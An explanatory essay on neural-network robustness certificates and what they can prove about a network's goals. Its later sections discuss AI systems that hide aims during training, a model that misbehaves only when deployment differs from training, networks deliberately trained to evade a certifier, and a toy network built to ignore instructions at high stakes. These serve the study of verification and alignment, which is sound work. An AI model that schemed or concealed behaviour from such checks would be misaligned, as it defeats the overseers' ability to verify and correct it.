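# What robustness certificates can and cannot show about a neural network's goals

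## What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one chosen input. Early writers on AI safety hoped for much stronger proofs about an AI's own code, up to a proof that a program able to rewrite itself would keep the goals its designers gave it. Such proofs need code that someone can reason about, but a neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numbers, the weights, are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that manual reasoning about large networks is impossible because their structure "renders them incomprehensible to humans". The main kind of proof that survived is the robustness certificate, which proves only local stability. It responds to a defect reported in *Intriguing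 properties of neural networks* (2013). Close to a picture that a network classifies correctly, there is often another that looks the same to a person but that the network gets wrong. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. After stronger attacks broke many of the early defences, some researchers turned to defences that came with a proof. In 2017 the program Reluplex proved properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee for a method that works even for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

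How far such a proof can bear on a network's goals depends on what exactly it states.

### The statement

Write f(x) for the answer that a network f gives on input x. A certificate for x with radius ε is a proof of this:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars stand for a distance, whose definition varies between papers. A common choice is the largest change in any single coordinate; another is ordinary straight-line distance. In a photograph, the coordinates are the brightness values of the pixels. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) takes a photograph of a car and lets the brightness of every pixel change by up to 8/255 of the full range. The certified ball is then the set of all pictures within those limits, and the claim is that the network classifies each of them as "car". A proof is attractive because it covers the whole set, which is too large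 to test exhaustively.

The formula contains no true label. It compares the network's answer on one input with the same network's answer on another, so a network that gave every input the same answer would be certified everywhere. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) both write the formula with the network's top-scoring class on each side. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that changes the class. Papers often call this the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but identifying an adversarial example requires already knowing the right class.

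The formula also has no term for what the answer is for, what happens after the network gives it, or why the network gives it. The letter f stands only for a rule that turns inputs into answers. The claim covers only inputs within a distance ε of the original, so the network may do anything with an input slightly further away without contradicting the proof.

Requiring stability around every input, rather than around one chosen input, would force f to be constant, because steps of ε can connect any two inputs and the answer could not change at any step. Cullen and colleagues describe designs that instead let the classifier abstain and require only that two inputs within ε of each other never get two different definite answers. Strips of abstention then separate the classes. This requirement still does not involve true labels.

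A running system can compute a certificate for each input it receives, use the network's answer if the certificate holds, and abstain if it does not. This still works if an attacker has already altered the input by at most ε, because the original then lies within ε of the altered input, and a certificate around the altered input covers both. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that this symmetry fails for some kinds of change. If an attacker can insert words into a text, for example, the system has to check the texts that result from deleting words from the one it received.

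A certificate also applies to only one set of weights. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, varying only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. They stopped each run once the network reached 99.4% accuracy, then tried to certify the same 100 test images for every network. At a radius of 0.007, they could certify 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation across networks of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. Ten networks of one design are a small sample, but with a spread that wide, one network's certificates are poor evidence about another network trained the same way with a different seed.

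Robustness is one kind of specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification. Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten specifications on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and score five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One specification required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. So the fault lay in the specification, which a verifier cannot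 detect.

### One certificate, worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two possible answers, A and B. It computes a margin, the score of A minus the score of B:

m = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network answers A if m is at least zero and B otherwise. At the point (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1, so m = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the answer is A.

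If each coordinate can move by up to ε, the certified ball is a square in which x1 runs from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and x2 runs from −ε to ε. The certificate holds if the smallest margin in the square is zero or more.

Bound propagation computes a lower bound on that smallest margin by working out, layer by layer, limits on the network's output over the whole region. The simplest version tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. With ε = 0.1, x1 is at least 0.9 and x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.8. Because both are positive, the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and m ≥ 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. This bound is above zero, which completes the certificate. The true minimum is 0.8, so the bound is somewhat loose.

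With ε = 0.3, the same steps give a lower bound of 0.4 for both the sum and the difference, so m ≥ 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. A negative lower bound doesn't show whether the answer changes somewhere in the square. Here the answer never changes, because the true minimum is 0.4.

The pessimism has a simple cause. To make x1 + x2 as small as possible, x2 has to be −0.3. To make x1 − x2 as small as possible, x2 has to be +0.3. It cannot be both at once, but interval arithmetic treats the sum and the difference as if they could vary separately. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this the dependency problem, and in a complicated function it can make the limits far too wide. In the small network one can say exactly how much it costs. The interval bound works out at 1 − 4ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.25. For the true minimum, note that both ReLU inputs stay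 positive as long as ε is below 0.5, so x2 cancels:

m = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 1 = 2·x1 − 1.

The smallest value is 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.5. Just beyond that, at the point (0.49, 0), the network outputs B. Intervals therefore certify half the true radius.

A verifier can tighten the bound in two standard ways. The first is to carry expressions in x1 and x2 through the network instead of numbers, which lets the verifier perform the cancellation above and reach the full 0.5. In a larger network, some ReLUs may be active for some inputs in the ball and inactive for others. The verifier has to replace these with linear bounds, which loosens the result somewhat. The second way is to cut the region into pieces and bound each one separately. If x2 runs only from 0 to 0.3, the sum x1 + x2 is at least 0.7 and the difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.4, so m ≥ 0.1. The other half of the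 square gives the same bound by symmetry, so one cut is enough to produce a certificate. The table shows the lower bound on m after cutting the range of x2 into equal parts.

| ε | No cut | Two pieces | Four pieces | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

This cutting is called branch and bound. Combining it with bound propagation on graphics processors is still the best general method, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on an annual contest between verifiers.

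### Sound and complete

The example also illustrates soundness and completeness, two basic terms in verification. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true property given enough time. Interval propagation is sound because its lower bound never exceeds the true minimum. It is not complete, because at ε = 0.3 the property is true but the method fails to certify it. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence, since the network may be fragile at that point or the bound may be loose.

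Completeness is of little use without soundness. Szász and colleagues observe that a program that searches for a counterexample and declares the property true whenever it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexample. But the program will also approve any false property whose counterexamples it fails to find. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, was roughly of this type. It samples the input region and refines the most promising points, and its positive verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound", according to its own description. The scoring rules treated a wrong verdict as much more serious than a timeout. A correct verdict earned ten points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong verdict lost 150.

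Reluplex is sound and complete in theory. It can split on a ReLU, treating separately the case where the unit passes its input through and the case where it outputs zero. Once every ReLU has been assigned a case, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. The hand-worked network has two ReLUs and so at most four combinations of cases. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ, and each collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. In practice most splits are unnecessary, because the tightened bounds often settle the remaining ReLUs after Reluplex has split on about a tenth of them. Even so, one specification took roughly 110 hours of computing to prove for 41 of the networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on another four.

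How loose the bounds are depends on the network as well as the method. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that interval bounds "can be quite weak for general networks". They therefore trained the network against the bound itself, which produces weights that make the intervals tight. A good certificate from bound propagation thus often describes a network trained to be certifiable, and similar results may not hold for networks trained in other ways.

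The word "exact" can cause confusion in this literature. Cohen and colleagues use it for complete methods, whereas Cullen and colleagues use it for any method whose guarantee is not statistical, including interval propagation.

### Certificates from random noise

Bound propagation requires access to the weights and takes more computation as the network grows. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g without access to f's weights or knowledge of its design. To classify an input x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

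Suppose f gives its top answer on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then g gives that same answer everywhere within straight-line distance

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. With the same σ, the radius is 1.16 at p = 0.99 and shrinks to zero as p falls towards one half.

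Many classifiers are consistent with the observed p, and Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst case, the one whose vote for the top answer falls fastest as the input moves. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. If the input moves by a distance d, the top answer's share of its vote falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. In the example, a move of 0.3 still leaves about 75% of the vote, and the guarantee ends at 0.64, where the share reaches half. The argument doesn't depend on what f is, so it holds however large or opaque f is. No larger radius can be guaranteed from p and σ alone, because for any longer move there is some classifier with the same p for which g changes its answer.

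The guarantee comes with a stated confidence because no one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on p. They set the chance of issuing a false radius to at most 0.1% per certificate. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if f gave the same answer to every input, 100,000 samples could certify a radius of only about 4σ.

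The guarantee holds for g, not for the original network f, which may still change its answer right next to x. A deployed system does not run g exactly, since that would take infinitely many samples. It takes a vote over a limited number of samples and abstains when the result is too close to call. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to push the vote near a tie and force the system to abstain repeatedly. This does not violate the certificate, because g's answer has not changed.

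Researchers usually summarise a classifier by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which it predicts the given label and has a certificate of the stated radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. This figure depends on the labels people gave the test set, but the proof doesn't use them.

Sampling requires many runs of the network, and some recent work reduces that number by weakening the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the full procedure with a faster substitute, which they calibrate on a set of sample inputs. In one ImageNet test, smoothing certified 70% of images and needed 1,950 runs per certificate, while the substitute certified 56% and needed one. The substitute guarantees that, on average over many future inputs, it will certify at most 5% whose answer an attacker has flipped. This trade-off can be sensible for a busy system,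 but unlike the formula above, it gives no guarantee about any particular input.

### The proof and the running program

Most of these proofs concern an ideal network that computes with unlimited precision, while the deployed program rounds its numbers. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the deployed program.

The verifier also rounds its calculations, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged from the start. Their method is sound in theory, but they implemented it with finite-precision arithmetic for speed, added checks to keep the error small, and left a fully sound implementation as a future goal.

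The 2026 competition changed its rules because of a problem of this kind. Each tool receives a network, a specification and a time limit, and has to report either that the property holds or an input that breaks it. In earlier years the organisers accepted a counterexample that missed the constraints by a small fixed tolerance. This changed the property being tested, because a property can be true as written and false once the region grows slightly. A tool that proved the property and a tool that refuted it could therefore both count as correct.

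Under the new rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run it through a fixed reference program. If the output violates the property with no error allowed, the counterexample stands. If it does so only with an allowed error of 10⁻⁴, the organisers put the result in a separate category, giving the tool its points without penalising a rival that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference program also has finite precision, so the verdict in boundary cases still depends on which software runs the network. The hand-worked example is such a case at ε = 0.5, where the smallest margin is exactly zero and an error in the last digit can decide the answer.

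Verification tools can also make mistakes. In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, returned one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, returned 94 such verdicts. When a tool reports that a property holds, others mostly have to trust the program. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term aim of having tools produce proofs that others can check. Until then, "proved" in this field usually means that a program built on a sound method reported that the property holds, which is strong evidence but slightly weaker than a theorem.

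### Two senses of "goal"

Nothing so far refers to goals. We have to define "goal" before asking whether certificates can show anything about a network's goals, and people use the word in two ways.

In the behavioural sense, a network's goal is what its behaviour is directed at across situations. An observer attributes a goal to the network after seeing it reach similar outcomes from different starting points and change course when something gets in the way. This description does not specify how the network works internally.

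A network has a goal in the internal sense if some process inside it predicts what the available actions would lead to, ranks those outcomes and picks the action whose outcome ranks highest. The goal is the criterion it ranks by. A chess program that searches through future positions and scores them has a goal in both the internal and the behavioural sense.

The collision-avoidance networks have a goal in the behavioural sense but probably not in the internal sense. Over a wide range of encounters, their advisories steer the aircraft away from others. But the weighing of outcomes took place earlier, on another computer, when engineers solved a planning problem that balances the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. They stored the resulting advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. The networks replace that table with less than three megabytes and reproduce its advice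 in a few layers of arithmetic.

Conversely, two systems may act alike in every situation anyone has observed but rank outcomes differently internally. Their behavior would then differ only in situations nobody has seen yet.

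## The view that certificates say nothing about goals

Some people argue that certificates carry no information about goals, because two networks can give the same outputs throughout a certified ball and behave differently outside it.

1. A certificate constrains a network's answers only inside its certified ball.
2. A network's goal shows itself in what the network does across situations, most of which lie outside every certified ball.
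3. Two networks can give the same answers throughout all the certified balls and different answers outside them.
4. So networks with different goals can hold identical certificates, and the certificates do not settle which goal a network has.

Premise 1 follows from the formula for a certificate. Cullen and colleagues stress that the certified answer may also be wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

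Premise 2 is less obvious, and an experiment helps show what evidence about a goal looks like. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small maze and had it walk to a marked square one step at a time. They then mirrored, rotated or transposed the maze, or swapped the start with the destination, and found no significant change in how well the model did. This suggests that the model was heading for the square and not just favouring certain layouts. But to reach the square in a mirrored maze, the model has to step left where it used to step right. The evidence for a goal here is that the model's answer changes with the situation so that the outcome stays the same, whereas a certificate proves that the answer does not change.

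The experiment also found a tendency that appeared only when the researchers changed the mazes. In mazes where a key opened a door on the way to the square, the model always fetched the key and reached the square. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Nobody could have learned this from the mazes with a door, because an agent drawn to keys acts the same there as an agent that only needs one to open the door.

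One objection to premise 2 is that there may be no fact about what a network's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals. A mouse that walks towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and which of these counts as its goal depends on how finely the observer describes goals. But if goals depend partly on the observer, a proof about one small region is no better able to settle them, and premise 2 still holds if "goal" is replaced by "conduct in the situations people care about".

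One of their examples even supports this argument. They consider a definition on which a system has a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its decisions, and imagine a mouse in a grid with a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it moves, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking the hole. Similarly, a network's decision never varies inside a certified ball, so every goal that favours that decision throughout the ball predicts the network's behaviour there equally well.

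### Two networks with the same certificates

Premise 3 has a short proof by construction. Take the small network from the hand-worked certificate, with margin

m = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1.

It answers A when m is at least zero, and interval bounds certify that answer at (1, 0) with radius 0.25. Now define a second network (the letter g no longer stands for a smoothed classifier):

g = m − 10·ReLU(x2 − 3).

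Inside the certified ball, x2 is at most 0.25, so x2 − 3 is at most −2.75 and the new ReLU outputs zero. Interval propagation also gives zero, because a ReLU whose input is negative over the whole region has lower and upper bounds of zero. The lower bound on the margin is therefore the same for g as for m, and so is the certificate. Tighter methods also give both networks the same certificate, and the true radius at (1, 0) is 0.5 for both. Every certificate for m on a ball that stays below x2 = 3 also holds for g.

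| Input | m | Answer of m | g | Answer of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | A | 1 | A |
| (0.75, 0.25), a corner of the ball | 0.5 | A | 0.5 | A |
| (1, 3) | 3 | A | 3 | A |
| (1, 3.5) | 3.5 | A | −1.5 | B |
| (1, 5) | 5 | A | −15 | B |

Suppose that A means "follow the instruction", B means "ignore it", and x2 measures how much money is at stake. With x1 held at 1, m follows the instruction however high the stakes, while g ignores it once x2 passes about 3.33. An observer who saw both networks over the full range would describe their goals quite differently, even though their certificates at (1, 0) are the same.

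These networks are too simple to have a goal in the internal sense, where some process inside the network ranks outcomes. A certificate is a statement about inputs and answers, so two networks that compute the same function satisfy the same certificates whatever happens inside them, including any ranking of outcomes. The internals can still affect whether a verifier finds the proof. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two ReLU networks that compute the same function, with outputs between 0 and 1. Interval propagation gives the correct upper limit of 1 for one network and a limit of 1.5 for the other. This difference comes from how the arithmetic is arranged, and reading a goal into it would be a stretch.

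The trick also works in higher dimensions. One extra ReLU is enough when all the certified balls lie on one side of a plane. When the balls surround the region to be altered, a designer can instead use the "local bump" built by Baader and colleagues, a small ReLU network that outputs 1 throughout a chosen box and falls to zero just outside it. For any region clear of the bump, interval propagation returns exactly zero. Given a network with finitely many certified boxes, the designer can therefore mark out any finite number of other boxes with narrow gaps around them and choose an answer for each. Adding a bump for each box, scaled to outweigh the original margin there, forces the chosen answers and leaves every certificate unchanged. The designer lacks a free choice only in the gaps.

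*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) proves a related theorem about any continuous classifier that is robust around a chosen set of points, whatever it does elsewhere. Some network agrees with the classifier on those points, and interval propagation can certify the network there. The paper's construction grows exponentially with the size of the input domain, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient general construction exists. Even so, certificates don't prove what a network's goals are, because altering an already certified network takes a much smaller construction. The number of ReLUs in one bump grows only in proportion to the number of input coordinates, and comes to several thousand for a small picture of a digit.

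For randomized smoothing the result is approximate, because Gaussian noise can move an input any distance. With σ = 0.5 at the point (1, 0), the region where g differs from m begins six standard deviations away, so about one noisy copy in a billion lands there. A certificate based on 100,000 samples would almost certainly be the same for both networks.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects theorems on how hard it is to certify alignment in general, but the two-network construction would hold even if verification took no time or computing power.

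### Entailment and evidence

The construction shows that a certificate does not entail a goal. It doesn't follow that a certificate is no evidence about a goal, as the word "nothing" implies. Training does not pick networks at random from all those that fit, so the existence of g doesn't show that training is likely to produce it.

The same gap appears in a dispute about scheming. Some writers fear that AI systems will behave well in training while hiding other aims. One argument for this fear is that far more possible schemers than honest systems would do well in training. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject such reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, citing a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those examples gets nearly all the other problems wrong, so someone counting functions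 would expect the network to fail on problems it has not seen, but such networks do generalise to them.

Training can also reach the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on the test data, where guessing gives 50%. Their weights were close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. The relation between m and g is similar. Belrose and Pope also note that training favours functions whose outputs change little as the inputs change. On the line x1 = 1, g falls by nine units for every unit of x2 beyond 3, while m rises by one, so this preference would tend to favour m.

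This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the construction that certified networks probably misbehave elsewhere, but it has two limits. First, Goldstein's team obtained the poisoned networks by training for them, and a developer who wanted to hide some behavior from a certifier could do the same. Second, doing well on held-out data of the same kind is a weaker achievement than behaving as intended in new situations.

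The question of evidence has a standard form. Suppose a network has either the intended goal or some other one, and it then earns a set of certificates. The odds on the intended goal change like this:

odds after = odds before × P(certificates | intended goal) / P(certificates | other goal).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If 60% of the networks with each goal would earn the certificates, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. If 60% of networks with the intended goal would earn them, but only 40% of networks with the other goal, the ratio is 1.5 and even odds become three to two.

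*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) holds that safety claims should survive severe tests, and that the evidence must bear on conditions absent from the evaluation. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false, so passing it yields a large likelihood ratio. Certification is a severe test of the claim that an answer is stable, but it would severely test a claim about goals only if networks with the wrong goal usually failed it.

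### What could move the odds

The ratio can differ from one only if whatever gives a network its goal is correlated with how easily the network can be certified. Such a correlation is plausible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, describes tasks in which a classifier can reach high accuracy by combining many weak clues, each easily upset by a small change to the input. A robust classifier has to ignore those clues and rely on ones that stay reliable under the change. If the reliable clues are the ones people meant the network to use, certificates will be more common among networks with the intended goal, and the ratio will exceed one.

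The correlation could also run the other way. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied twenty image classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered inputs. These classifiers relied more on the background of a picture than ordinarily trained ones did. This is because an attacker with a limited total amount of change has to spread it more thinly when the network uses the background as well as the object. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the attacker can change both without weakening the change to either. In the paper's mathematical model, the effect then appears only when the background features are larger in scale than those of the object.

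Moayeri and colleagues tested adversarial training, not certification, so their result doesn't carry over directly. But if certified networks gain stability in the same way, certificates will be more common among networks that track the wrong thing than among those that track the right one, and the ratio will fall below one.

The closest evidence on certified networks themselves comes from *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of methods that train networks to be certifiable. *CTBENCH* tested digit-reading networks on fifteen kinds of corruption that were absent from their training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training greatly improved accuracy on some corruptions and seriously reduced it on others, such as changes in brightness. So the training that produces certificates alters behavior well outside the balls. However, a network's rank in certified accuracy was not strongly correlated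 with its rank on corrupted digits. An observer who already knows that a network had certified training therefore learns little more about its behavior elsewhere from the number of certificates it earned. These tests also measured only how accurately networks read digits, which is very different from whether they have a particular goal.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

How much a count of certificates can show about a network's goals also depends on how much the count varies for unrelated reasons. For example, Le and Cao trained ten digit-reading networks that differed only in the random seed, and the share of certified images was 83 percentage points higher in the best network than in the worst.

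Le and Cao repeated the exercise at other radii and on a second task, deciding whether an image of the Martian surface shows frost. They also split each set of 100 images in half and checked whether the networks with many certificates on one half also had many on the other.

| Task | ε | Mean certified share (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
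| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The high correlations for digits mean that the spread comes from real differences between the networks, not from the researchers' choice of images. For Mars frost, that choice seems to matter much more.

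If the data and training settings fix a network's goal, then all ten digit networks share one goal even though their certified shares vary widely, so a count of certificates is weak evidence about the goal. As an invented example, suppose that networks with some other goal have a certified share ten percentage points lower on average, and that both groups' shares follow bell curves with the same spread. A network that scores 54.3%, the average for the intended goal, then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favor of that goal, which barely changes the odds. A network one standard deviation above that average has a ratio of only 1.5.

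The spread is narrower for networks trained to be certifiable than for Le and Cao's, which were trained in the ordinary way. *CTBENCH* reports standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.68 points across three seeds. With so little noise, a ten-point gap between networks with different goals would be nearly conclusive evidence that certificates carry some information about goals. But networks trained to be certifiable also mostly earn certificates on the same inputs. At a radius of 0.1, networks from six different training methods all earned a certificate on 9,743 of 10,000 test digits, and none of the six did on 93. If their failures had been independent, the figures would have been about 9,062 and zero. Whether a digit gets a certificate therefore depends heavily on the digit, and a certificate that almost every network earns can hardly distinguish between goals.

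Two limitations weaken the evidence from the seed study. First, the 28.9-point spread was measured where the curve of certified share against radius is steepest. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the average certified share drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in radius, so a difference of about one-seventh in the radius that a network can typically sustain would be enough to produce the spread. Second, the verifier had only five minutes per image, so some of the images it failed to certify may have been stable.

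More importantly, Le and Cao did not measure goals, and changing the seed may also change a network's goal. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the seed can produce image classifiers that perform substantially differently on corrupted pictures, even though they score about the same on ordinary tests. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats this as a current problem in medical imaging. If seeds change how networks act in new situations, some of the variation in certificates might be correlated with those changes, and the ratio would then differ from one. The seed study cannot be used to check this, because it has no data on what the ten networks do outside their balls.

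Researchers could measure directly whether certificates give evidence about goals by trying to certify many networks, each known to pursue one of two goals, and comparing the certification rates of the two groups. Großmann notes that researchers have already produced networks that competently pursue the wrong goal in a new setting, but none of the studies above made this comparison. Certificates prove nothing about a network's goals, but no one has shown that they give no evidence about them. Any such evidence is probably weak, and nobody yet knows which goal it would favor.

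People who see certificates as a first step towards proving safe conduct can accept the two-network construction and still think it is too early to give up on certificates. The network g can misbehave only on inputs that no certificate covers, and further proofs might reduce the number of such inputs. The two sides disagree on four questions: whether a stable answer is a correct answer, whether certified regions can cover the inputs that matter, whether behaviour can reveal a network's goals, and whether anyone can combine many local certificates into a guarantee of safe conduct.

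## The view that certificates are a first step towards proving safe conduct

People who see certificates as a first step argue that the methods behind them can prove other statements about a network, including statements about conduct that people care about. They do not claim that a certificate reveals a goal, but if such proofs covered enough of the network's conduct, its goals would matter less.

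### From stability to other specifications

Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind set out an early version of this programme in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019). They use the programmer's definition of a bug, which is any behaviour that departs from the specification. Their list of specifications includes resistance to small changes in the input, safety constraints that rule out catastrophic failures, and predictions that agree with the laws of physics. They regard small changes to images as a good place to develop the methods before moving on to "properties directly relevant in the real world".

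The general form of such a proof is

for all x in R, P(x, f(x)),

where R is a region of inputs and P is a condition on the input and the answer. A robustness certificate is the special case where R is a certified ball and P requires an unchanged answer, but bound propagation also works on larger regions.

The two small networks with identical certificates show what a different specification can do. A means "follow the instruction" and x2 measures how much money is at stake. Take the specification "answer A whenever x1 = 1 and x2 lies between 0 and 10". For the first network,

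m = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1.

Over this region x1 + x2 is at least 1, so the first ReLU outputs at least 1, and the second outputs at least 0. Therefore m ≥ 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which is just enough to prove that the network follows the instruction at any stakes in the range. The second network, g, answers B at (1, 5), so the specification is false for g and no sound verifier will certify that g meets it.

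On this view, the two-network argument shows that local stability is too weak a property, so we should prove a stronger one. This has limits, since a designer could build a third network that misbehaves only when x2 exceeds 10. But anyone who knows which situations matter can at least ask for a proof about them.

The example was easy because one input coordinate represented how much was at stake. A language model reads text, and nobody knows how to write "requests where a lot of money is at stake" as limits on the numbers that encode the text. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that "correct" behaviour is often hard to specify precisely. They suggest that systems could start from partial specifications written by people and learn the rest from feedback.

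They want proofs because testing can miss failures. Agents that DeepMind had trained to find a goal in simulated mazes matched people on average but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. Random testing almost never found these mazes. A deliberate search found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find, but when such a search finds no failures, that doesn't prove there are none.

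### Ruling out only catastrophes

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed aiming for systems that may make mistakes but never fail catastrophically, a much weaker goal than correct behaviour.

Christiano separates benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. It may act erratically, or in a way that helps an attacker. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. Christiano cares most about malign failures, because they work systematically against what people want, and doubts that eliminating every benign one is possible or necessary. By this standard, most of the failures that robustness certificates now rule out are benign. For example, Kohli and colleagues show a classifier that mistakes a slightly altered picture of a sloth for a race car, but the classifier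 isn't pursuing a goal. Christiano proposes using the same tools against malign failures.

The distinction between an ordinary mistake and competent work against a person can be unclear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the plan that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search may find a plan that exploits the error, turning an ordinary mistake into competent work against the person. Christiano hopes the distinction will be clearer for systems designed to accept correction, but calls this hope speculative.

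Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses Christiano's notion of "acceptable" behaviour, which has to meet two conditions. First, people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour at all times must not make a hard task much harder. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing of interest is acceptable, but deceiving the people in charge would not be.

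Why not just test for this? Hubinger works through a simple case. Suppose that each of a model's responses is acceptable with the same unknown probability, and that every value of this probability is equally likely beforehand. After n acceptable responses in training, the chance that at least one of the next m responses is unacceptable is

m / (n + m + 1).

After a million acceptable responses, the chance of at least one unacceptable response is about 1% over the next ten thousand and about 50% over the next million. Testing therefore gives real assurance only when the model will be used much less than it was tested. Even then, the model must be used in situations that resemble those in training. A model trying to deceive its developers would look for differences between the two and misbehave only when it found one.

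A proof would avoid both problems, but proofs about large networks are very hard to find. Christiano gives two reasons why this one might be feasible. Developers can train a network to be easy to verify, as Gowal and colleagues did with interval bounds, and the property may be "easy", meaning that the network satisfies it with slack.

A loose method can prove a property only if the network satisfies it by at least as much as the method underestimates the margin. In the small network with x1 = 1, the true smallest margin over the range of stakes is 1 and the interval bound is 0, so the proof succeeds even though the bound is 1 too low. With x1 = 0.8, the network still answers A throughout the range, with a smallest margin of 0.6, but the bound drops to −0.2 and proves nothing.

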